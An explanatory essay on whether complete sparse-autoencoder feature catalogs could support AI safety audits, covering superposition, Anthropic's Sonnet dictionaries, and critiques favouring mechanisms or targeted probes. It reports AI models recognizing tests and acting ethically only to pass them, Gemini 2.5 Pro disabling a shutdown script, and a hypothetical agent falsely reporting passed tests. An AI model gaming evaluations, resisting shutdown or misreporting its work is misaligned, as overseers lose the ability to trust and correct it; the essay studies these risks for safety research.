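# Would a Complete Catalog of Model Features Deliver Safety-Relevant Understanding?

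## Features, dictionaries and what a safety audit asks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. Some of them have spent several years listing the concepts that language models represent, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "error in this code". If the list were long enough and its labels accurate, an auditor could in principle search it for dangerous entries. Whether that would work depends on how researchers make the list and what the auditor wants to find out.

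### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Anyone with the model's weights can read the numbers, but they come without labels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in an introduction for general readers that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help".

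A few neurons in language models respond to only one kind of input, but most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an older vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If each neuron responded to just one thing, such as dogs or French, labeling the neurons would be enough to catalog a model's features.

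So researchers shifted their attention from neurons to directions, which can combine many neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that researchers take the model to represent, often as a direction in its activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. No one has a definition that settles which properties count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes concepts they have not yet discovered. The third, which the paper adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper describes this definition as slightly circular.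 The choice of definition matters for a complete catalog because it determines how many features there are to find.

Elhage and colleagues also set out the superposition hypothesis, which earlier papers had suggested. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, since activity along one registers faintly along the others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, two of them are seldom active at the same time, so there is little interference.

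"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a very small network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

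Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest case, in which two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found a second case, in which one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four mutually exclusive situations. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favors firing in two. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and some researchers suspect it is more a convenient description than a fact about the network.

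### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large unknown set, researchers need to recover that set. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network with a very large number of units, which learns to reconstruct each of the model's activations using only a few of those units.

Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value for every unit:

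fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each unit a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to the units' values:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction, and b is one more learned offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a great many activations:

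‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction penalizes inaccuracy. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between an accurate reconstruction and fewer, weaker active units. Each value is multiplied by the length of its direction because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

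A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a dictionary is the full set of latents that one autoencoder learns. Many papers also call latents "features", but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to several different ideas. The distinction matters here because a latent that the autoencoder learns may not match a feature of the model.

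In a toy example, activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents whose directions point 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also analyze. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, and every offset is zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so the latent values are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0).

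But the values 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild (2, 0) just as well, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Infinitely many other settings would too, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first setting and 0.5 for the second. The penalty also introduces a small distortion, which practitioners call shrinkage. Lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training would settle on 1.95.

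Now suppose two features are present at once, the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder's products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent is active, even though the second feature is also present, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. The dictionary could have expressed this activation perfectly with values of 2, 1 and 0, but the encoder computes its values in a single quick pass and did not find them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats this encoder error as a source of failure separate from the choice of dictionary. An auditor should therefore be cautious about concluding that a concept is absent because its latent is inactive.

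Newer designs change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. TopK versions keep a fixed number of latents per token, and JumpReLU versions learn a threshold above which a latent counts as active. Both still trade reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and that showing whether the latents match what the model represents requires separate evidence.

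Bricken and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested it at scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They studied the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, at a single point halfway through the network. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents.

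In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with the rest left as reconstruction error. The 65% doesn't measure the share of concepts found, because a rare concept adds little to the total variance, however much it matters when it appears. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only roughly 12 times as many live latents, about 12 million. Some of these responded to deception or biological weapons, which prompted much of the safety interest, though Templeton and colleagues did not think they had found anywhere near all of Sonnet's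 features.

### From dictionary to catalog

At this stage a dictionary is a set of numbered directions. It becomes a feature catalog when each latent has a label and someone presents the set as a list of what the model represents. Nobody can label 12 million latents by hand, so language models write the labels.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for labeling latents, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent activates. It then shows a second language model 40 short excerpts in which a given latent was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and prompts it to describe what they share. To score the description, a language model receives it with a fresh mix of excerpts and has to pick out the ones that activate the latent, which is easy if the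 description is good. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labeling at $200 per million latents, so labeling all the live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2,400 at their prices.

Money, then, is not an obstacle to labeling, but accuracy may be. If the labeling model is given only the strongest examples, it tends to produce a precise label that fits those and misses the weaker ones. If it is given examples from the whole range, the label can become too vague to be useful. Some latents have no simple pattern in the text that activates them and can be understood only through their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes a model toward words about reputation. Other latents rarely activate. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, 15% did not activate on the 10 million tokens, which left nothing to label them from, though the share fell to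 1% on text closer to the original training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat a label as a hypothesis, for which selected examples that fit are weak support. A stronger test uses texts that resemble the label's subject but should leave the latent inactive.

Researchers in genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, have worked with parts lists longer than those in any other field. They built a near-complete list of human genes, argued over which stretches of DNA should be called "functional", and spent decades working out what the listed parts do. The comparison to a feature catalog is limited because a gene is a physical stretch of DNA, while a latent is the output of a second network that might have come out differently.

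### Four things an audit may want

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, defines an alignment audit as an investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives. In practice, auditors may want to find a known danger, find an unknown one, state that a danger is absent, or predict what the model will do in new situations. These goals require different things from a catalog. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that some goals require understanding a few components and others require understanding the entire model.

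Often the auditor can name the danger in advance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits for four behaviors, including interfering with shutdown and rigging an evaluation that decides whether the model stays in use. An automated auditor puts the model through constructed scenarios twenty times, and a second model grades how far the audited model went. These tests measure only behavior. A catalog could add a check of the model's internals, but that check needs only one reliable entry for the danger in question, even if the millions of other latents are missing or mislabeled. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, might do the same job without a catalog.

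A catalog's breadth becomes important when auditors don't know what to look for. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective but cannot guess its content can't write a test scenario or find examples to train a probe, but can search a catalog. The catalog has to include a wide range of features, with labels that make sense to a reader who did not expect them. It doesn't have to be complete, because one good lead is enough to start an investigation.

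An absence claim is far more demanding. If a developer wants to state that a model has no machinery for helping to build biological weapons, every missing entry and every wrong label weakens the claim. The latents must also activate whenever their concept is present. For a few hand-picked latents, Templeton and colleagues could check that the concept was present when the latent was strongly active, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent activates on text that matches its label.

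Auditors who use no catalog also struggle to rule out serious problems that their audit did not surface. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this as one of two major challenges for alignment audits. One answer is to narrow the claim. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and on two harmless ones. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. They infer that the audit would detect open sabotage attempts by current Claude models. Five models is a small sample and the conclusion covers only open sabotage, but within those limits there is evidence for a claim that the danger is absent.

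Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. Even a flawless catalog of features would not be enough for such prediction. Each entry records only what a latent responds to or, at best, the effect of changing that latent alone. A new situation may activate familiar latents in a combination that no one has seen, and to predict what the model would do, an auditor has to know how the later layers use those latents together.

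## The case for cataloging every feature

The main reason to catalog every feature, rather than a useful selection, is to support claims that a model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing alone can't establish this because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues suggested going through the model's features instead. With a complete list, researchers could make statements that begin "for every feature in this model", which would in a sense cover everything the model can do, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

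### Enumerative safety

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) calls this goal enumerative safety, credits it to the Toy Models paper, and describes it as an "ambitious dream". As the paper defines it, researchers would use a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations in terms people can understand, and that explanation would guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive.

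Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a known range of inputs, but safety depends on the worst case, over inputs that may look quite different. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah thought a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", but he described the idea as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. Completeness was a common ambition in the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode.

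Cataloging features is attractive because a model has far fewer features than possible states. Forty features that are each either on or off can combine in about a trillion ways. An auditor who understood all forty, and could work out what a combination does from what its members do, would not have to examine every combination.

Elhage and colleagues also saw that the simplest use of the list, checking that it contains no feature for deceptive behavior, would fail because any model that has learned much about the world will represent deception. They suggested that an auditor instead try to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are sets of features and the connections through which they produce a behavior. Such features might be active when the model summarizes a spy novel, for instance, but have no influence on how it reports its own work.

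None of these authors sets the argument out step by step, but it appears to need five premises:

1. A model has one definite set of features, which does not depend on the tool that researchers use to find them.
2. Researchers can find the whole set, and can tell when they have done so.
3. The label on each entry correctly describes what the feature does inside the model, as well as which text activates it.
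4. Dangerous behavior always runs through features on the list, and an auditor can work out from the entries and their connections when it would occur.
5. All of this remains true on inputs unlike those the researchers used to make the list.

If all five are true, an auditor who has gone through the list can say that the model will not behave in a given dangerous way.

Someone would also have to read the catalog, which could have millions or billions of entries. Olah hoped that features would form families. Anthropic's researchers had already found neurons in language models that seemed to follow the pattern "token X in language Y". An auditor could learn the pattern instead of reading every case, much as people can use a huge database because it has a structure. Alternatively, AI systems could do the reading. Olah thought this might be necessary, but worried about relying on AI to check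 that AI is safe.

In principle, an easier way to get the list is to build a model without superposition and go through its neurons. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing activity, but the networks then performed worse, and they expected a large loss of performance in real language models. The alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model.

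### What the Sonnet dictionaries added

In 2023 the evidence came from small models. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial system. In May 2024 the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet largely resolved that doubt, and they made a complete catalog look more realistic in two ways.

Sparse autoencoders improved predictably with computing power. The compute needed to train one is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and found that the lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute followed an approximate power law, meaning that each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same fraction. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, so they could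 use these trends to plan the training of their largest autoencoder.

The smooth decline in the loss suggested that more computing power would bring steady progress toward a complete catalog, though it does not show how many features remain. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had, and they considered this impractical without far more efficient methods.

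The contents of the dictionaries were also encouraging. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to security flaws in code, backdoors, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. One responds to people biding their time while hiding their strength, and another to sudden betrayals. An auditor checking a model for signs of scheming might well begin with entries like these.

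Many of the latents respond to a concept in very different forms. The dictionary's training data contained no images, yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to pictures of the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, the bridge latent was the most active in every language. The backdoor latent responds to photographs of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. This handful of examples gives some support to the premise that a catalog will still work on unfamiliar inputs.

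Templeton and colleagues examined one latent closely before labeling it. It was active on a Python function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt" and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It was not active on misspellings in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, which led them to the label "code error". They suspected that other latents cover other kinds of error, so even this careful check does not show that the latent is active on every coding mistake.

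Templeton and colleagues then tested whether latents affect what the model writes by steering, which means changing a latent's value and observing the output. At every token, they split the activation into the part that the dictionary could rebuild and the reconstruction error. They clamped one latent (held it at a fixed value), left the error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the altered activation.

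| Latent | Clamped value, relative to its observed maximum | Sonnet's usual output | Output with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times | A correct C program that copies a string | A program that reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Flattery | 5 times | An explanation that "Stop and smell the roses" is an old saying | Lavish praise for the user who claimed to have invented it |
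| Scam emails | 10 times | A refusal to write an email asking for money | An urgent request for $1,000,000 |
| Internal conflict | 2 times | A claim to have forgotten a word on request | The word itself, and an admission that Sonnet cannot forget it |
| AI assistant | −2 times | "I am an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic" | "I am a person who is here to help you" |

Setting the code error latent to a high value made Sonnet produce an error message for code that had no error. Setting it to a negative value made Sonnet predict what some faulty code would have printed without the bug. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a plan to lie to the user.

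Steering is good evidence that these labels describe something the latents can do, since the labels came from the text that activates each latent and also predicted its effect on the output. It is weaker evidence about the millions of other entries, because Templeton and colleagues picked the examples. Interesting results also usually required pushing a latent beyond any value it had reached on the dictionary's training text. A latent that causes flattery at five times its maximum may do something less obvious at its normal strengths.

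Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude too much from the existence of such latents. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Sonnet was trained on vast amounts of text, including many stories of betrayal and killer robots, so it would be strange if it did not represent them. When they clamped a latent for hatred at twenty times its maximum, Sonnet's output alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation, but they did not conclude that it would write such things in normal use. They said the work showed that many latents were plausibly useful for safety, but did not show that any were useful in practice.

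Templeton and colleagues gave another example of how a catalog could mislead. They asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it felt, and looked for latents that were active on these questions but not on a question about the weather. These included one for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and another for ghosts and souls. An auditor could easily take the first as a warning, but they point out that it might be active when Sonnet explains that its training has made it harmless. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know when the latent is active and what the rest of the model does with it. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this need when they turned from features to circuits.

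### Amodei's brain scan

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case to a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the long-term goal to a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and gaps in its abilities. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor might use one MRI to diagnose a disease and another to check whether treatment is working.

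Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, though his essay gives no calculation for that figure. He acknowledged that the Sonnet dictionaries had captured only a small fraction of what was probably there. If Sonnet contained a billion concepts and each of the roughly 12 million live latents in its largest dictionary matched a different one, that dictionary would cover just over 1% of them. Sonnet was a mid-sized model, so the real share could be smaller.

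Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote in the essay that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, so the company's goal was much more ambitious than his own forecast.

Both are more modest than enumerative safety. A scan could detect most problems without a complete list of features, but it would not show that a model has no problems. The essay returns to the stronger hope only in places. Amodei noted that, at the time, the only way to discover a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, was to try it. He suggested that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically by looking inside the model. Blocking all of them seems to require close to full coverage of the model's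 features.

Amodei also anticipated that readers might ask "So what?" even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model. He conceded that a gap remained between this knowledge and its practical use, and described early experiments in which teams looked for flaws that colleagues had planted in a model.

In 2026 the Sonnet team still hoped for much wider coverage but did not suggest that it was near. When Templeton and colleagues reposted their paper that May, they called their set of features incomplete in the abstract and acknowledged that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether it faithfully captures the model's computations. They hope that developers will one day be able to tell reliably whether a model is lying, and to detect and stop help with biological weapons. To widen coverage, they propose making autoencoders more efficient, for example by dividing the latents into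 groups and running only some of them on each token, or by learning rare features from less data. *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's information sheet for general readers, similarly says that knowing how models organize concepts lets people work out what the models are "thinking", but only "to some limited degree".

### Dangers nobody thought to test for

Even without a guarantee, there are two good arguments for making the catalog as broad as possible. It can contain features nobody would have thought to build a probe for, and once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder, finding a relevant latent often takes only a prompt or two.

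Templeton and colleagues found the internal conflict latent in this way. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which its design makes impossible, and Sonnet answered that it had. When they looked at the latents active just before the false answer, they found one for dilemmas and mixed feelings. They say they might not have predicted this latent in advance, but increasing its activation was enough to get a truthful answer.

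Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, at first guessed wrong about how it represents the board. They looked for features such as "black has a piece here", but the model represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, with features such as "the present player has a piece here". Templeton and colleagues also cite this case, observing that dictionary learning would not have relied on the researchers' initial assumption.

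A wrong guess can also seem to succeed. Olah gives the example of a vision model that has a dog-head detector in one layer and only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. A probe trained to find dog heads in the earlier layer would still work well, because those parts together predict a dog head, and researchers would wrongly believe that the layer has a dog-head feature.

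Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on a small scale. They built simple probes from the few examples they had used to find certain latents, subtracting the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. However, probes built from so few examples are at a disadvantage, and Templeton and colleagues left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

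The Human Genome Project's supporters made a similar promise. With the complete human sequence, geneticists could search all the genes for those involved in a disease, instead of guessing at likely candidates and checking them one at a time. When US President Bill Clinton announced the first draft in June 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. A complete list appealed to both fields because researchers could compile it before deciding which questions to study with it.

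Even with a complete catalog, researchers still need some idea of what to look for. The Sonnet dictionaries were too large to inspect in full, so Templeton and colleagues mainly searched them with prompts about concepts that interested them. They found latents for deception and biological weapons partly because they looked for them. The internal conflict latent was less expected, but they already had a suspicious answer to investigate. Researchers could still miss a danger in the catalog if nobody has imagined it and it has not yet affected the model's behavior.

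### Tests that a model can recognize

The other argument is that a model's behavior during testing may not reliably show how it will behave afterward. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only during the test, and its answers there could be identical to those of a model that always behaves well. Amodei compares relying on outside behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but it would be a mistake to depend on them. Auditors have to look for any difference between the two models in their internal computations.

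Both Amodei and Templeton et al. compare interpretability to a test set, the data that machine learning researchers hold back from training to check the result independently. Training might teach a model to appear safe without making it safe, and interpretability could expose this, provided training has not also shaped what the auditors see. Amodei therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model to produce better-looking features or circuits. They should also avoid consulting interpretability results too often while adjusting training, since each adjustment leaks a little information about those results into the training process.

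The scan would also have to work in the situations that matter, which may be unlike the dictionary's training text. Besides the carry-over from text to images, Templeton and colleagues found it hopeful that some latents respond both to general discussion of a concept and to specific instances of it. For example, the latent for unsafe code responds to essays about security flaws as well as to flawed programs. If that holds widely, a dictionary trained on text that discusses a danger might also detect the danger itself. They described these observations as very preliminary.

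This is a strong argument for looking inside models, but a good probe does that too. Completeness starts to matter when a scan finds no sign of deception, because an auditor with a partial catalog cannot tell an honest model from one whose deception runs through a feature missing from the catalog.

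## The case for mechanisms or targeted tools instead

A complete catalog would reliably reveal deception only if deception always involves a feature that the catalog could list. Some researchers doubt this, because they see features as similar to a program's variables and expect the danger to lie in how the model uses them. Others doubt that anyone will understand a large model well enough to guarantee anything, and want interpretability researchers to work on particular safety problems with whichever tool works best.

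### Features as variables in a program

Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued the first position in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The essay distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some or many of the features they use as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported. But more examples like the Golden Gate Bridge latent do little to support the strong one, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, even if the model also represents features in other ways.

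Catalogs also depend on monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong claim and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalog completely describes the model. Together they form the strong feature hypothesis, which Smith argues enumerative safety needs. Smith later called it an extremely widespread and influential view, also known as "SAE realism", though perhaps few researchers would defend it if asked directly.

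The simplest counterexample is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step several times has to track how many repetitions it has done. If a language model did something similar within a single pass through its layers, it might use one direction for the count. The computation would depend on that direction, but the direction would match nothing in the text. Forty excerpts in which the count had reached three might include a recipe, a contract and a football report. A labeling model given these excerpts would find no common subject, or would invent one. Only someone who already understood the loop could label the entry correctly.

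Even a feature that corresponds to something in the text can mislead an auditor who reads only its label. Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back, and found some latents that appeared to record whether that noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated these latents most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so a label based on those examples would have left out the latents' role in these sentences. Borrowing from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Smith suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

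A correct label can also leave out what feeds into a feature, which an auditor has to know to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar text. Suppose a catalog labels a feature "Arabic". The feature might detect only letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. These two possible features would behave differently on Persian, which uses a version of the same alphabet.

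A longer list of features doesn't necessarily bring more understanding. Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes with three colors and three shapes, six features in all. A dictionary with too many latents might instead learn all nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". It would have more entries but obscure the fact that the model handles color and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every piece of training data. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory, who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

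### Knowledge without an entry

Smith also thinks that a model may know things for which it has no feature, so a catalog of features would miss them. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a cell in a spreadsheet or a rule written in a program, from tacit ones. A system has tacit knowledge if it reliably behaves correctly even though no part of it represents what it knows.

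Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if using each representation required another one, the explanation would never end. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to choose a move, and a second picture would have to be used in turn. At some point a mechanism must simply move knights correctly, and it need not contain a statement of how knights move.

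DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a clearer case because it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A. The program explicitly represents its final choice and its estimates of how good individual positions are. But its reason for preferring A may exist only in the search as a whole, so a complete catalog of the network's features could still have no entry for that reason.

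Smith asks whether a model would need an explicit representation of a goal to act as though it had one. Animals behave in many ways as if they were trying to maximize their reproductive success, but most have no representation of that goal, only many separate habits that together serve it. If models can work the same way, an auditor could search a complete catalog of a model's features for dangerous goals, find none, and still be wrong about how the model will act.

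A related argument about deception goes a step beyond Smith's essay. Suppose a coding agent tells a user that all the tests passed when two of them failed. Whether this is deception depends on the combination of what the agent represents about the tests, what it is trying to achieve, and what it expects the user to believe. The report would be a mistake if the agent had no record of the failures, and fiction if it was writing dialogue for a play. An honest agent also has to keep track of test results, predict how users will react, and try to get its work accepted, so the features involved could each have a harmless label in the catalog. Deception would be a relation among those features, and the catalog might have no single entry for it.

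A model could still compute that relation and store the result. It might keep a false story consistent over a long task more easily if it had a feature marking which statements are false, and a catalog could list that feature. The deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet show that models can have explicit features for the concept, but not that every deceptive act would have to use one.

Smith has no example of a language model that deceives tacitly, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The chess case shows only that tacit computation is possible. Tacit computation may matter more for agents, which can try an action, read the result and try something else. Some of an agent's reasons may be spread over hundreds of such steps, and a catalog of its activations at any one step would not contain them.

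How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to show. Smith accepts that dictionaries can turn up examples of something worrying, but showing that a model contains nothing dangerous also requires assuming that everything dangerous is explicit and understandable. The alternative is to work out the program the model runs, circuit by circuit. Elhage and colleagues planned to find the features first and then the circuits, but Smith suggests this may be the wrong order, since features may sometimes be only a by-product of circuits.

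Working out a model's mechanisms is much harder than reading a list of its features, and people who favor mechanisms need to explain how anyone would do it for a frontier model. Some are optimistic. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are already readable enough for researchers to study its circuits directly. Smith's team at DeepMind was more pessimistic.

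### Tools judged by results

In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, which means recovering a network's whole program from its weights. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Smith co-wrote, explains the decision. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, helped found the field. Several months before the announcement, Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast and summed up his position as being that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead".

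Nanda's main reason is that models are too messy. In the interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said of the many complications, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda and colleagues list several of these complications:

- Models may spread features over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would catch only part of them.
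- Dictionaries leave a substantial reconstruction error, which shows no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, so the error isn't just noise.
- When researchers remove one component, others may compensate. This is called self-repair, and it means that a component can matter even if removing it seems to change little.
- Modern systems write long chains of reasoning, call outside tools and act over many turns, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complex than a single pass through the network.
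- Researchers can build models that are easier to interpret, but nothing suggests that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

Some researchers suspect that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors behind a model's behavior, and a long tail of obscure rules of thumb that also affect performance. Most of the successes in interpretability research came from the legible part. A safety guarantee would have to cover the tail as well, because a rule that matters only in rare situations could still cause a disaster in one of them.

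So the team now asks whether a method helps with a specific problem. A project begins with a real goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Since the researchers can't study future models, they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should indicate progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt, training a probe and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

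Their leading example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model than the Sonnet that the dictionaries were made for. Its rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's standard alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might have included concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behavior, but they doubt that it did. If they are right, Anthropic fixed a flawed safety test while understanding very little about the model.

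In another case, DeepMind's researchers were able to explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it, though the behavior could easily have been mistaken for self-preservation. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

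Nanda and colleagues think they wasted time in 2024 by judging sparse autoencoders on their reconstruction error and sparsity. Both measures improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what the lower error allowed researchers to do. The team learned more from trying autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. It still considers autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody expected, but thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for are usually better off collecting examples of it.

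Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, had made a similar complaint when the Sonnet dictionaries appeared in May 2024. About two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, with a probability for each. Together, these implied about 3.7 successes, and he counted three. Anthropic had found features related to safety, which he accepted as a useful proof of concept, but had not removed a harmful behavior in a way that could compete with existing methods.

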